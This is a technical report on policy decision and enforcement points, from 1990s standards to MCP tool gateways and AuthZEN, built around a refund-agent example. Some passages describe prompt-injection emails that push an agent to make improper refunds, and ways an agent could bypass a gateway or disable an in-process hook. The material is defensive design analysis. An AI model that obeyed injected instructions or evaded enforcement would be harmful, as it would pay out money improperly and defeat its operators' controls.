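# Policy decision and enforcement points, from IETF policy frameworks to Open Policy Agent, Cedar and agent tool gateways

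## Why systems separate deciding from enforcing

Access control determines which users and programs may do what in a computer system. Many systems divide this job between two components. A policy decision point (PDP) evaluates policy and returns a decision on a requested action. A policy enforcement point (PEP) intercepts the action, requests the decision and enforces it. The division comes from 1990s standards work on open computer systems and on sharing network bandwidth. In 2026, cloud vendors apply it to software agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and acts by calling tools.

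Suppose a customer-service agent may call a refund tool when it acts for a user named John, for amounts under $500, and never for an order more than 90 days old. John and the $500 limit come from *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the Amazon Web Services documentation for its agent platform, AgentCore. This report adds the 90-day rule, which is harder to check because a refund call does not include the order's age.

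Suppose the agent produces a call to refund $300. An enforcement point holds the call before it reaches the refund tool and sends the decision point a request that names the user, the action, the system and the arguments, here an order number and $300. The decision point finds a rule that permits John to refund less than $500. To apply the 90-day rule, it also needs the order date, which it gets from the order database. That database is a policy information point (PIP), a source of facts that the decision point needs but that are not in the request. The order is three weeks old, so the decision point allows the call and the enforcement point forwards it.

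Suppose the agent now requests a $700 refund. No rule permits it, so the system denies the call and the refund tool never receives it. Under default deny, the system refuses any request that no policy permits, so nobody had to write a rule against $700 refunds. A $300 refund on a four-month-old order matches both the permission and the prohibition. It is also denied, because in the scheme AWS describes, a matching prohibition always overrides a matching permission.

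### Bandwidth and RFC 2753

The terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" come from work on routers. In the late 1990s the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, was adding a way for applications to reserve bandwidth. An application used a signalling protocol called RSVP to request a guaranteed level of service from the routers along a path. Before accepting, each router ran an admission check that compared the size of the reservation with the capacity left. This check could establish whether the bandwidth was free, but not whether the user should have it.

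Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000), in *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, set out to fill that gap; the IETF published their framework in January 2000 as RFC 2753. Network managers, they argued, needed to control reservations by criteria such as the identity of the user or application, security considerations, and the time of day or week. They define the PDP as "the point where policy decisions are made" and the PEP as "the point where the policy decisions are actually enforced". On their own these definitions are close to circular. The architecture gives them content. The enforcement point always runs on the network node, where the traffic is, while the decision point may sit on a separate policy server and serve many nodes. The basic exchange has four steps:

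1. A message or event that needs a policy decision reaches the enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point builds a request from the admission details, such as the amount of bandwidth, and adds any "policy elements", single pieces of information such as a user's identity or credentials.
3. The decision point applies its rules and returns a decision, sometimes with extra material for an error message.
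4. The enforcement point accepts or denies the reservation.

The refund call works the same way, with dollars in place of bandwidth. The RFC also requires the enforcement point to contact the decision point even when a request contains no policy elements, so that clients cannot avoid the policy by omitting their identity.

The decision point may also notify the enforcement point at any time that its decision has changed, for instance to end a reservation when the user's account balance runs out. This feature is less useful for tool calls. A reservation lasts long enough to be ended early, but a refund is complete once the tool has run, so the decision point usually can't revise its decision after allowing the call.

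### Older functions and later names

The core of the framework was in place more than two years before publication. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 1997), a working draft dated 21 November 1997, contained the same two definitions and the same exchange.

The division itself appeared earlier in X.812, the International Telecommunication Union's *Information technology* (1995), a general framework for access control approved on 21 November 1995, two years before that draft. The identical text became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1996). X.812 calls the two components the access control decision function and the access control enforcement function. Its definition of the enforcement function is better than any in RFC 2753 because it makes the function part of the access between an initiator and a target "on each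 access request". That amounts to complete mediation, the property that every relevant action must pass through the enforcement point.

ISO/IEC also list the inputs to a decision: information about the initiator, the target and the request; the policy rules; and context such as the time of access or the initiator's location. The decision function may also use information retained from its earlier decisions. An initiator can be a human being or a "computer-based entity" acting for one, so a language-model agent fits the 1995 scheme.

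The supporting roles got their names later. *AAA Authorization Framework* (Vollbrecht, 2000), published that August as RFC 2904, uses "policy information point" for the place where a decision point can get facts such as resource status, session state or the time of day. Its drafts may have used the term sooner. RFC 2904 has no policy administration point (PAP). That term appears in *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002), the first version of a policy language from OASIS, an industry standards consortium. XACML defines the PAP as the entity that creates a policy. In practice, it is the component people use to write and publish policies.

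A component with that job already existed under another name. *Policy Framework Architecture* (Waters, Wheeler and colleagues, 1999) shows a "policy management tool" above a store of rules, with the decision point and the enforcement point below. By September 1999, *Policy Framework* (Stevens, Weiss and colleagues, 1999) had replaced the names of those two points with "policy consumer" and "policy target". Vollbrecht lists both pairs of names.

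Whatever its name, this is where an intention is turned into a rule. ISO/IEC explicitly leave that conversion out of their framework because they treat it as a matter of engineering design. The refund example shows why it needs care. AWS describe the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy code on the same page tests whether the amount is below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails the test even though it meets the stated requirement.

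### Reasons for the split, and its costs

The simplest reason is that one policy usually has to apply in many places. Stevens and colleagues describe the alternative, a central management program that configures each device on a network separately. Such a program must know every device's interface and capabilities, and often manages only the features that most devices share. They proposed centralizing the rules instead and deriving each device's behaviour from them.

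OASIS made the same complaint about companies in 2002. The legal, finance and personnel departments each own part of the security policy, and the mail, extranet and remote-access systems each enforce part of it. Staff configure every system by hand, which makes changing the policy expensive and unreliable. The passage reappears almost word for word in OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), the draft successor to XACML, perhaps because the problem has persisted, because nobody has revised the text, or both.

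Separation also lets rules change without changing the programs. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), AgentCore's policy component works outside the agent's code, so security, compliance and operations teams can set limits on tools without touching that code. If the company lowers John's limit to $200, someone edits one policy. If the limit were written into the agent and each tool that moves money, the same change would require several software releases, and someone would have to remember all of them.

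Audit is the third reason. Under the older practice, OASIS found it "virtually impossible" to get a consolidated view of the safeguards in force. A shared decision point can supply both the rules and a record of their use. Yavatkar and colleagues require that the decision point be notified when a local check has already refused a request, and when a request passes policy but fails because the router has no capacity left. Without the second report, the log would show a reservation that never existed. Similarly, a log of permitted refunds does not show whether they were paid.

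Consulting a separate decision point adds delay, however. A reservation travels through many routers, and if each one consulted a remote server, the waits would add up. Yavatkar and colleagues therefore advise against requiring every node to do so. Routers at the boundary of a network can enforce policy, and the routers inside can trust them. In their 1997 draft, they also considered letting the enforcement point cache earlier answers, but noted that it would have to detect when the facts behind an answer had changed. Delay probably matters less for agents, since a model generally takes far longer to compose a call than a rule engine takes to evaluate it.

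The split also creates a new point of failure. If the decision point crashes or the network between the two components breaks, the enforcement point has a request but no decision. RFC 2753 requires provisions for both cases but doesn't specify whether a router should then admit or refuse the request. Default deny doesn't resolve this question, because it applies when the decision point has run and found no permission. Attackers can also target the connection, so the RFC calls for the two components to verify each other's identity and recommends a secure channel between them.

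Loss of context is harder to fix. Code inside the refund tool already has the order record, which shows that the customer received half the money back yesterday. A decision point has only the request and whatever it can look up. Vollbrecht gives the example of a user's home organization, which can easily check whether the user may log in at this hour but cannot know whether a distant provider has a two-megabit path with fewer than four hops. RFC 2753 addresses this problem by letting the router evaluate policies that depend on local, fast-changing conditions. An optional local decision point there reaches a partial result, and the remote one makes the final decision. The RFC also allows the decision point and the enforcement point to share a machine, so a designer can keep the two roles separate without adding a network round trip.

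### Tool calls and untrusted text

A language model produces text, so to act on anything outside itself it emits a tool call, a structured request for other software to run a named function with given arguments. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for listing and calling tools on servers. Because the calls travel in a known format, a proxy between agents and tools can inspect, block or change them. Such a proxy is called a tool gateway, and in the refund case it is the enforcement point.

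Writing the limits into the agent's instructions, such as refunding at most $500 and only for John, makes a forbidden refund less likely but does not block it. The model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so a customer's email can insert a claim that a supervisor has approved a $700 refund. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The model may well disregard the claim, but if it doesn't, nothing stops the call. A rule at the gateway would still block the refund, because the decision point compares the $700 requested with the $500 limit and does not use the email's text. This holds only if the amount, the user's identity and the order date reach the decision point from sources that the email cannot alter.

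That protection also has limits. If an injected email tricks the agent into refunding $300 to the wrong customer, the policy permits the call. It also permits ten such calls in a row because, as AWS explains, each Cedar policy depends only on the current request and the data attached to it. To catch the tenth call, a system needs a running total, which is the kind of retained information that X.812 allowed for in 1995. The gateway limits what a deceived agent can do with any one call, and only while the agent has no other route to the refund tool, such as its own password.

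### A dated line of descent

Two systems can both separate deciding from enforcing without one being based on the other. Some of the links described below are documented, and others are only similarities in design.

| Date | System or standard | Link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | RFC 2753 | Resembles X.812, which is absent from its references |
| December 2002 | XACML 1.0 | Documented for the names, which OASIS credits to IETF work |
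| Early 2000s | KAoS policy services, for governing software agents | Resemblance: "guards" decide and "enforcers" apply the decision |
| 2016 | Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose decision engine | Same division; its language, Rego, takes after the query language Datalog |
| 2023 | Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language | Resemblance: one prohibition outweighs any permission, as under an XACML option |
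| March 2026 | AgentCore Policy (general availability) | Documented: it evaluates Cedar policies |

The first two rows need some explanation because the terms PDP and PEP have a documented link to the IETF but not to X.812. In its 2026 draft successor to XACML, OASIS credits the terms to RFC 3198, a glossary produced jointly by the IETF and an industry group for systems management. OASIS writes only that the terms "correspond" to the ISO functions, so the link between the IETF terms and X.812 rests on similarity.

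The later history of the terms is clearer. AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation's interface for sending requests to decision points, cites XACML and SP 800-162, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, for its two central terms. Logius, which publishes the Dutch government's version of AuthZEN, keeps the reference to XACML. NIST's glossary entry for *policy decision point* takes one of its definitions from an OASIS introduction to XACML.

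## How an enforcement point intercepts an action

An enforcement point can stop only the actions that pass through it. The usual standard for judging one goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the Air Force had mostly guarded its machines against outsiders and cleared every user for the most secret data on the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's view that with such sharing, a legitimate user may be malicious and write programs that subvert the operating system's controls.

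This work produced the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data or a device against a record of what that program may do. The system must invoke it on every access, users must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The first requirement is called complete mediation, and *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, made it a general design principle in 1975.

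The mechanism has to be small because someone must inspect it line by line, which is feasible only at that size. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that normal use doesn't reveal a mistake that opens an improper path, since normal users never try that path. Trying to break in can't replace inspection either. Anderson's panel knew of no "tiger team", a group assigned to attack a system, that had failed to break in, and it added that a failure would only have left the system's security unknown.

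The panel also held that security added to a finished system is unlikely to work. Tool gateways are such additions, because MCP, as Microsoft noted in April 2026, has no built-in point for evaluating policy before a call runs. The objection is somewhat weaker now than in 1972, because nobody expects a gateway to repair the language model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating the model as an untrusted actor, much as Anderson treated the malicious user, and checking its tool calls from outside. But the panel was pessimistic because controls must also cover the parts of the operating system that act on a user's behalf, and an add-on does not reach them. In an agent, the corresponding parts are the shell, the built-in file tools and the program that carries out the model's tool calls.

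### Partial coverage in RFC 2753

Under RFC 2753, a network's boundary routers can enforce policy on behalf of the routers inside. RFC 2753 calls a router or switch that does not support policy control a policy-ignorant node. Such a node treats the boundary routers as trusted nodes, meaning nodes within the network's administrative boundary whose requests do not necessarily need a ruling from the decision point.

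A tool gateway relies on the same assumption. It acts as the boundary router, and the refund server behind it is typically a policy-ignorant node, which runs any well-formed call that arrives with valid credentials. It also offers the same benefit, because a company with forty tool servers can put the check in one place without changing the servers.

Enforcement at a boundary fails if a request can reach the server without crossing it. A reservation from another network has to enter through a boundary router because the links into the network pass through one. An agent may use a gateway only because its configuration contains the gateway's address, and if it can open its own network connections, it can skip the gateway. To prevent this, an operator can set the tool servers to accept connections only from the gateway, or keep the servers' passwords and keys where only the gateway can read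 them.

### One refund call at a gateway

Suppose John's agent sends its call for a $300 refund over HTTP. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), every call is a separate web request with a body in JSON, a structured text format. The body contains the method (tools/call), the name of the tool and the arguments. The gateway holds the request and parses the body. Baran (2026), writing for the authorization software vendor Cerbos, warns in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* that a gateway buffers only a limited portion of the body, so the decision covers only that portion. It is safest to refuse an oversized call, because the refund amount might be in the part the gateway didn't read.

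Next the gateway establishes who is calling by verifying the request's access token, a signed statement from the company's login service that identifies the user and the servers that may accept the token. AgentCore Gateway also lets the operator restrict which client programs may connect, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*. The gateway must take John's name from the token and never from the request body, because the model writes the arguments there. If the gateway uses the agent's identity instead of John's, every refund runs with the agent's permissions and no limit specific to John can apply. Baran adds that a token issued to the agent has no standard way to name the human the agent is acting for. Draft standards from February 2026 try to address this by sending both identities to the decision point.

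The gateway then assembles its request to the decision point. The login service confirms John's identity and role, but the order number, the amount and the other arguments are unverified. AWS makes this distinction, yet its sample policy against refunds after 90 days reads the order date from the call's arguments. A deceived agent could supply a recent date, and the policy would accept it. The amount does not have this weakness, because the refund tool pays out the same figure that the decision point checked.

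The gateway then carries out the decision. If the call is refused, the gateway in Baran's example returns an HTTP 403 error and sends nothing to the tool server. If the call is allowed, the gateway forwards it, often with different credentials. Red Hat published a worked example in December 2025 that uses Kuadrant, an add-on for attaching access policies to a proxy. In the example, a developer named Alice logs in once and gets a token that works for three tool servers. If the gateway passed that token on, a compromised server could use it to impersonate her at the other two. The gateway therefore exchanges it for a token that names only the target server, and checks that the new token lists the requested tool among Alice's roles. GitHub's server needs a personal token instead, which the gateway fetches from a secrets vault.

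Swapping credentials prevents some ways of bypassing the gateway. An agent that has never held Alice's GitHub token cannot use it to call GitHub directly. But the agent still holds her broad token, which the code-review server might accept if the agent can reach that server over the network.

Some calls cross the gateway twice. In the 2026 version of MCP, if the refund server needs John to confirm the amount, the server returns a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The client could have changed the arguments in between, so the gateway has to check the repeated call as a new one.

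### Gateway, tool server or agent runtime

Gateways differ in which parts of a call their rules can check. AgentCore policies can check the user, the tool and the arguments. In agentgateway, an open-source proxy, MCP-specific rules can check the tool's name, the server and the user's token but not the arguments, according to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, so an operator has to put the $500 limit in a separate policy on the route. Red Hat's example checks only whether Alice has the tool, so it would treat a $300 refund and a $700 refund alike. A gateway can also run without blocking anything. AgentCore has a log-only mode for trying out policies on live traffic, and if an operator forgets to turn it off, the gateway will keep logging forbidden refunds but letting them through.

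AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* accurately describes interception of all agent traffic "through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateways". This description doesn't cover tools that the agent reaches another way.

A check inside the tool server is best placed to achieve complete mediation for its own tool, because every route to the refund code ends there. The server can also consult the order record. It cannot safely leave every check to the gateway, as a shopping-cart example from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, shows. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so a server that needs to remember a cart between calls gives the agent an identifier to send back. The identifier shows which cart the call concerns but not that the caller owns it, so the server has to check ownership on every call.

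A tool server can check an action without holding the rules itself. The draft standards that Baran describes allow either a gateway or a tool server to act as the enforcement point and consult a shared decision point. AWS objects to writing the rules into each tool because they become hard to audit. A bigger obstacle to placing the check in the server is that anyone can host an MCP server. A company cannot add a check to a server that another firm runs, or count on a hostile server to apply one.

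The third placement is a hook in the agent's runtime, the program that turns the model's output into actions. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that was in public preview in April 2026, sits between the MCP client and the tool servers and has integrations for more than twenty agent frameworks. Microsoft also intends it for ordinary function calls, which may never cross a network. The toolkit also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the agent receives them, and inspects what the tools return.

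Local tool servers show the difference between a hook and a proxy. In MCP's other transport, stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through the server's input and output streams (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A proxy has no network connection to intercept, but a hook in the client can still check the messages. A gateway can also check them if it starts the server itself, as in agentgateway's sample configurations.

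The entries below follow from where each check sits, and assume that each one works as designed.

| What the agent does | Gateway | Refund server's own check | Runtime hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the refund tool through the gateway | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Calls the refund server directly, using a password it holds | Missed | Covered | Covered only if the agent makes the call through the hooked client |
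| Calls a tool server that its client started locally | Missed, unless the gateway starts that server | Missed | Covered |
| Edits a file with a built-in tool | Missed | Missed | Covered if the hook includes built-in tools |
| Runs a shell command | Missed | Missed | The hook reads the command but does not control the programs it starts |
| Runs a script that opens a network connection | Missed | Covered only if the script contacts the refund server | Missed once the script is running |

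The hook covers the most kinds of action and is the easiest to disable. If it runs as a library in the agent's process, it shares memory and files with the code it is supposed to control, so an agent that can run code there or edit its own configuration may be able to remove it. Baran cites a standard from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, that requires the decision point to be isolated from the agent's execution environment. This isolation does not protect the hook, though, and once the hook is gone, the decision point receives no requests. A gateway on another machine is harder to tamper with, provided the agent has no permission to change the gateway's policies.

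Red Hat's example gateway clearly exceeds Anderson's size limit, because a call can involve a proxy, a policy add-on, a router, a login service and a secrets vault. The policy may be short enough to verify, but if the proxy parses a call incorrectly, it could still send the decision point the wrong tool name.

For shell commands and scripts, the enforcement point has to be in the operating system or the network, as a sandbox or a firewall. Baran acknowledges that neither of the proxies he compares covers an agent with direct network access, and calls control of outgoing traffic "the other half". Operators can also limit what an agent could do if it bypassed the gateway. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub runs the MCP server in its agent workflows read-only and sends write operations through a separate job with its own permissions, so an agent that bypassed the gateway would reach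 a server that cannot write.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

Before an agent calls a tool, its client requests a list of available tools. A gateway can shorten that list for each user. AgentCore Gateway does so by partial evaluation, evaluating the policies while some inputs are still unknown. When John's client requests the list, the gateway has his identity but no refund amount yet, so the refund rule reduces to the condition that the amount be below $500. A later call could meet that condition, so the refund tool stays on the list. For a colleague whom no policy permits to make refunds, the rule fails on identity alone, and the gateway omits the tool.

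Red Hat's gateway gets a similar result by looking up permissions. One component reads Alice's permitted tools from her token and writes them into a signed header that is valid for five minutes. The component that assembles the tool list verifies the signature and removes any tool not in the header, which leaves Alice's agent with four. Without the signature, a client could forge the header and grant itself more tools.

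A shorter tool list helps the agent work. AWS warns in its tool-authorization guidance that offering hundreds of tools makes a wrong choice more likely, and Baran notes that a model with no refund tool on its list won't use turns retrying a call that was bound to fail. But a model can still try to call a tool that was filtered out, because it can produce any tool name as text. It may find the name in an injected email or in a list from earlier in the conversation, or guess it. AWS's claim that filtering eliminates a whole class of risk, because the model cannot try to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists, is therefore too strong.

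Lists also go out of date. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) has each server specify how long a client may treat a list as fresh (five minutes in its example). It also allows the client to use an expired copy if it cannot fetch a new one. If an administrator withdraws John's refund permission while the client is using a cached list, his agent may still list the refund tool. A server must also mark each list as public or private. If it marks John's filtered list public by mistake, a shared proxy may serve it to his colleagues. The specification therefore requires servers to control access to each tool separately rather than rely on that marking.

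Whether the gateway filters the tool list can depend on where the decision is made. Under agentgateway's own MCP rules, the proxy automatically removes forbidden tools from the list. In Baran's set-up, agentgateway uses an external decision point that allows or denies the whole list request, so an agent allowed to list tools sees every tool's name. Baran regards this as a leak of names but not of privileges, since a call to a forbidden tool still fails. That holds as long as the gateway checks every call, including calls to tools it never listed.

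### What the 2026 headers reveal

Until July 2026, a gateway had to parse a request's JSON body just to learn whether the request was a tool call, as Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 requires clients to copy some of the information in the body into HTTP headers, the labelled lines that precede it.

| Header | What it contains | When the client sends it |
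|---|---|---|
| MCP-Protocol-Version | The version of MCP in use | Every request |
| Mcp-Method | The kind of request, such as tools/call | Every request |
| Mcp-Name | The name of the tool or prompt, or the address of a resource | Tool calls, prompt requests and resource reads |
| Mcp-Param- plus a name | The value of one argument | When the tool's definition marks that argument and the call includes a value |

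For John's refund, the required headers identify the request as a call to the refund tool, and his access token identifies him. This is enough to decide whether John may use the tool, but not to apply the $500 limit. The amount appears in a header only if the tool's developer has marked it, and the specification restricts this to text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so a tool can expose an amount it takes as 30050 cents but not one it takes as 300.50 dollars. The gateway can read the headers without parsing the body, but it must still decrypt the request because the headers travel inside the same encrypted connection.

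A dishonest client could name a harmless lookup tool in the header and the refund tool in the body, and a gateway that reads only headers would forward the call. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ. The gateway at the boundary thus relies on the server behind it, whereas in RFC 2753 the inner routers relied on the boundary. If the server skips the comparison, the gateway may have checked the name of a different tool from the one that runs.

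Older versions of MCP do not require the comparison. Under the specification, intermediaries that enforce policy on these headers "should" verify the version and reject requests with an older version or none. This is not a "must", so a gateway can keep accepting old clients and still conform. Clients send names that contain unusual characters in Base64, which represents arbitrary data in plain characters, so an intermediary has to decode a name before testing it. If a gateway skipped this step, it could let an encoded name through when checking against a list of forbidden tools, but would refuse the name when checking against a list of permitted tools, as default deny requires.

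The Model Context Protocol project's statements about how far a gateway may rely on the headers are consistent if a header counts only as a description of the request. In its release announcement, the project (2026) wrote that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly", while the proposal that introduced the headers forbids intermediaries to treat their values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced them. Suppose a call carries a customer's account number in a header. Once the server has confirmed that the header matches the body, the gateway's rule and the server's action concern the same account, but the gateway still has to establish from the user's verified identity that the user may access it.

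## What the enforcement point asks and what the answer can say

After a gateway parses John's refund call and verifies his token, it must send the facts to the decision point in a form the decision point can read, and the decision point must reply with something the gateway can carry out. Standards bodies have published several specifications for this exchange since 2000. All of them allow a plain yes or no, but they differ in what else a reply may contain and in what an enforcement point must do with an instruction it cannot follow.

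### COPS and requests that stay open

In January 2000, the IETF published RFC 2753 and a protocol to go with it. In *The COPS (Common Open Policy Service) Protocol* (Durham, Boyle and colleagues, 2000), the router opens a TCP connection to the decision point and keeps it open. Both sides send short keep-alive messages, so each notices if the other stops responding. Most of the exchange uses four types of message.

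| Message | Sender | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Enforcement point | Describes an event that needs a decision and gives it an identifier, the handle |
| Decision | Decision point | Gives a command for that handle, such as admitting or removing a reservation, and any further data |
| Report | Enforcement point | States whether it carried out the decision, or supplies usage figures for accounting |
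| Delete | Enforcement point | Ends the request and gives a reason, such as a timeout or a change of route |

The decision point stores each request until the router deletes it. RFC 2753 allows the decision point to end a reservation early. To do this, it sends a new decision for the same handle with a command to remove the reservation, which the router must carry out. The router's delete message then includes a reason code showing that the decision point caused the removal. The decision point can also use stored requests in later decisions. For example, it could refuse a user's third reservation because two others are still open.

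The report message tells the decision point what happened after it decided. A report of success can mark the moment when billing starts.

Besides a command, a decision may include data for the router to apply, or data to replace part of the message the router is handling. If the decision includes an object of a type the router does not recognize, the router must delete its request because, as Durham and colleagues explain, it cannot comply with information it cannot read. It may then submit the request again. This rule prevents a router from admitting a reservation when it recognizes only part of the decision.

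### Installing policy in advance

In this model, which the IETF called outsourcing, the router requests a decision about each event as it happens. *COPS Usage for Policy Provisioning (COPS-PR)* (Chan, Seligson and colleagues, 2001) used the same messages for provisioning, in which the decision point installs policy on the router before the events occur. When the router starts, it sends a request that describes its hardware, software and capabilities. The decision point replies with all the policies relevant to that device, such as packet filters, and then sends only changes. The first request stays open as a channel for these changes, so most decisions are not replies to a specific query.

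If the router cannot install an update, it must return to its last good configuration and report at least the first error. The decision point can then send a corrected version. If the router can only approximate a policy, it may install the approximation, provided it adds a warning to its report. While the connection lasts, nobody can change that area of policy from elsewhere, even from the router's own console.

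For refunds, outsourcing means the gateway submits every call for a decision. With provisioning, it would receive the $500 rule in the morning and apply it all day. Calls would not wait for a remote server, but the gateway would evaluate the rule itself and so contain a small decision point. A cut in John's limit would take effect when the update reached the gateway.

COPS-PR was not widely adopted. In June 2002 the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the architecture of the Internet's protocols, held a workshop for network operators and protocol developers. *Overview of the 2002 IAB Network Management Workshop* (Schoenwaelder, 2003) reports that the developers reached rough consensus against spending IETF resources on COPS-PR, although the workshop made no formal recommendation on it. The operators had hardly used it but assumed that it did not meet their requirements. For instance,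 they needed to save a device's configuration and reload it later, which COPS-PR did not make easy.

The IETF reclassified COPS-PR as Historic in April 2016. *Reclassification of COPS-PR and SPPI to Historic* (2016), also by Schoenwaelder, attributes the decision to the technology's limited deployment and to the IETF's configuration work having moved to a newer protocol, NETCONF, and its modelling language, YANG. The base COPS protocol remains a Proposed Standard.

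This history is evidence against COPS-PR, but not against installing policy in advance. At the same workshop, the developers listed COPS-PR's transactions and automatic rollback among its strengths, and the operators asked for standard ways to push configurations to devices.

### XACML's request and its four decisions

XACML standardizes the content of requests and responses, and leaves the way they are sent to other specifications. The current edition is OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017). An XACML request is a set of attributes grouped into categories, mainly subject, resource, action and environment. For the $300 refund, John's identity goes under subject, the order number under resource, the refund and its amount under action, and the time of day under environment.

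Two features of the XACML format suit agents, although its designers had other software in mind. It has separate subject categories for the user who makes a request, an intermediary that passes it on and the code that generated it, so a request can list both John and his agent as subjects. Each attribute can also include its issuer. A gateway could therefore list the login service as the issuer of John's role and leave the amount, which the model wrote, without an issuer. A policy could then accept roles only from that service.

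The response contains one of four decisions:

- **Permit**: the policies allow the $300 refund.
- **Deny**: the policies forbid it, for instance because the order is four months old.
- **NotApplicable**: no policy covers the request. A $700 refund gets this result if the only rule permits refunds below $500 and nobody has written a general prohibition.
- **Indeterminate**: the decision point could not finish evaluating, for example because the order database did not respond.

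If an attribute was missing, an Indeterminate response can list it, and the enforcement point may add it and resend the request. NotApplicable shows administrators a gap in the policies that a plain refusal would hide, but somebody has to decide how the gateway handles it. XACML defines three kinds of enforcement point for this purpose. A deny-biased one allows an action only on a Permit, which amounts to default deny. A permit-biased one blocks an action only on a Deny, so it would allow the $700 refund. The standard doesn't define how the third kind, the base enforcement point, behaves on NotApplicable or Indeterminate.

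### Obligations that the enforcement point cannot carry out

A Permit or a Deny can come with obligations, which are instructions the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision. Policy authors can attach them to a rule, a policy or a set of policies, according to webfarmr.eu's *What is a XACML Obligation?*. If the company requires the gateway to email a supervisor about every refund above $200, the response to John's call is a Permit with an obligation to send the email. XACML 3.0 also has advice, which takes the same form but which an enforcement point may ignore. For example, the gateway could receive advice to show the customer a satisfaction survey.

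If the gateway has no way to send email, it must refuse the refund. *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a thread on the OASIS users' mailing list, quotes a committee draft of version 3.0 that requires conforming enforcement points to deny access "unless they understand and can discharge all" of the obligations. The detailed rule for a base enforcement point is slightly stricter. It allows access only if the enforcement point also *will* discharge them, so a gateway that can send the email but has that function switched off must refuse too.

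The details depend on the kind of enforcement point and on the decision.

| Enforcement point | Permit with an obligation it cannot carry out | Deny with an obligation it cannot carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Refuses | Unclear: the rule is to deny "only if" it can carry out the obligation |
| Deny-biased | Refuses | Refuses |
| Permit-biased | Allows | Allows |

The permit-biased row contradicts the general requirement to deny. The unclear entry concerns a base enforcement point that cannot carry out an obligation attached to a denial. Suppose the policies forbid a refund on a four-month-old order and oblige the gateway to alert the fraud team, but the alert system is down. Read literally, the rule no longer lets a base enforcement point deny the refund. This is probably unintended, and the general requirement suggests that the gateway should refuse the refund. A deny-biased gateway avoids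 the problem.

While defining a formal semantics for XACML, Margheri (2012) asked in *XACML 3.0 Obligations* whether a decision becomes Deny or Indeterminate when a base enforcement point cannot understand an obligation. According to a reply there, the decision remains Permit, but the enforcement point acts as if it had been Deny, and the decision point "has no way of knowing" that the obligation failed. The decision point's log will therefore show a refund as permitted even though the gateway blocked it. COPS covered this case with its report message, but XACML's response format has no counterpart.

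An obligation can also fail after the action has gone through. The gateway has to determine whether it can send the email before it allows the refund. If the mail server accepts the message and loses it an hour later, the customer already has the money. An obligation is most reliable when the enforcement point can complete it before the action, for example by writing a log entry and forwarding the call only after the entry is saved to disk.

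### The refund as an AuthZEN request

The AuthZEN interface, final since January 2026, covers the same exchange in a much smaller format. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, give a request three required parts (subject, action and resource) and an optional context. John's refund could look like this:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "john@example.com" },
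  "action":   { "name": "refund",
                "properties": { "amount": 300, "currency": "USD" } },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "1042" },
  "context":  { "agent": "customer-service-agent" }
}
```

The request has only one subject, so the agent goes into the context. The format has no standard field for the issuer of a fact, so the finished request doesn't show that the name was verified and the amount came from the model. The request also lacks the order date. The gateway could add it to the resource's properties; otherwise the decision point has to look it up. Gazitt and colleagues include these properties in the format because many decision points are stateless and expect the caller to send every relevant attribute.

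A minimal reply is `{"decision": true}`. If the value is false, the enforcement point must block the request. This rules out the permit-biased option, which is an improvement for a refund gateway. But a prohibition, a gap in the policies and a failed evaluation all produce false. The decision point can include the reason in an optional context object, though each product may use its own format.

The context object is also the only place for an obligation. Gazitt and colleagues say it might contain obligations, reasons, advice, user interface hints or instructions for a stronger login, but they leave its meaning and format outside the specification. If an enforcement point receives a decision of true and does not understand the context, it "MAY choose to reject the decision". In standards language, "may" means that an action is optional, so an enforcement point that ignores the context and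 pays the refund also conforms.

Suppose the decision point returns true with an obligation to email the supervisor, but the gateway does not recognize that obligation. Under XACML's deny-biased rule, the gateway must refuse the refund. Under AuthZEN, the gateway may allow or refuse it, and the policy author cannot predict which without knowing how that gateway behaves. With AuthZEN, a decision point can therefore no longer make permission conditional on an action by the enforcement point unless the two vendors have agreed on this separately.

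The looser rule exists because some context is only informational. One of the AuthZEN specification's sample contexts contains only the response time in milliseconds and some facts about the environment, and a gateway that refused a refund because it did not recognize a timing figure would be useless. XACML avoids this problem by separating obligations, which an enforcement point must understand, from advice, which it may skip. AuthZEN puts both in one object without a label. A single reserved field for mandatory instructions might be enough to restore the distinction.

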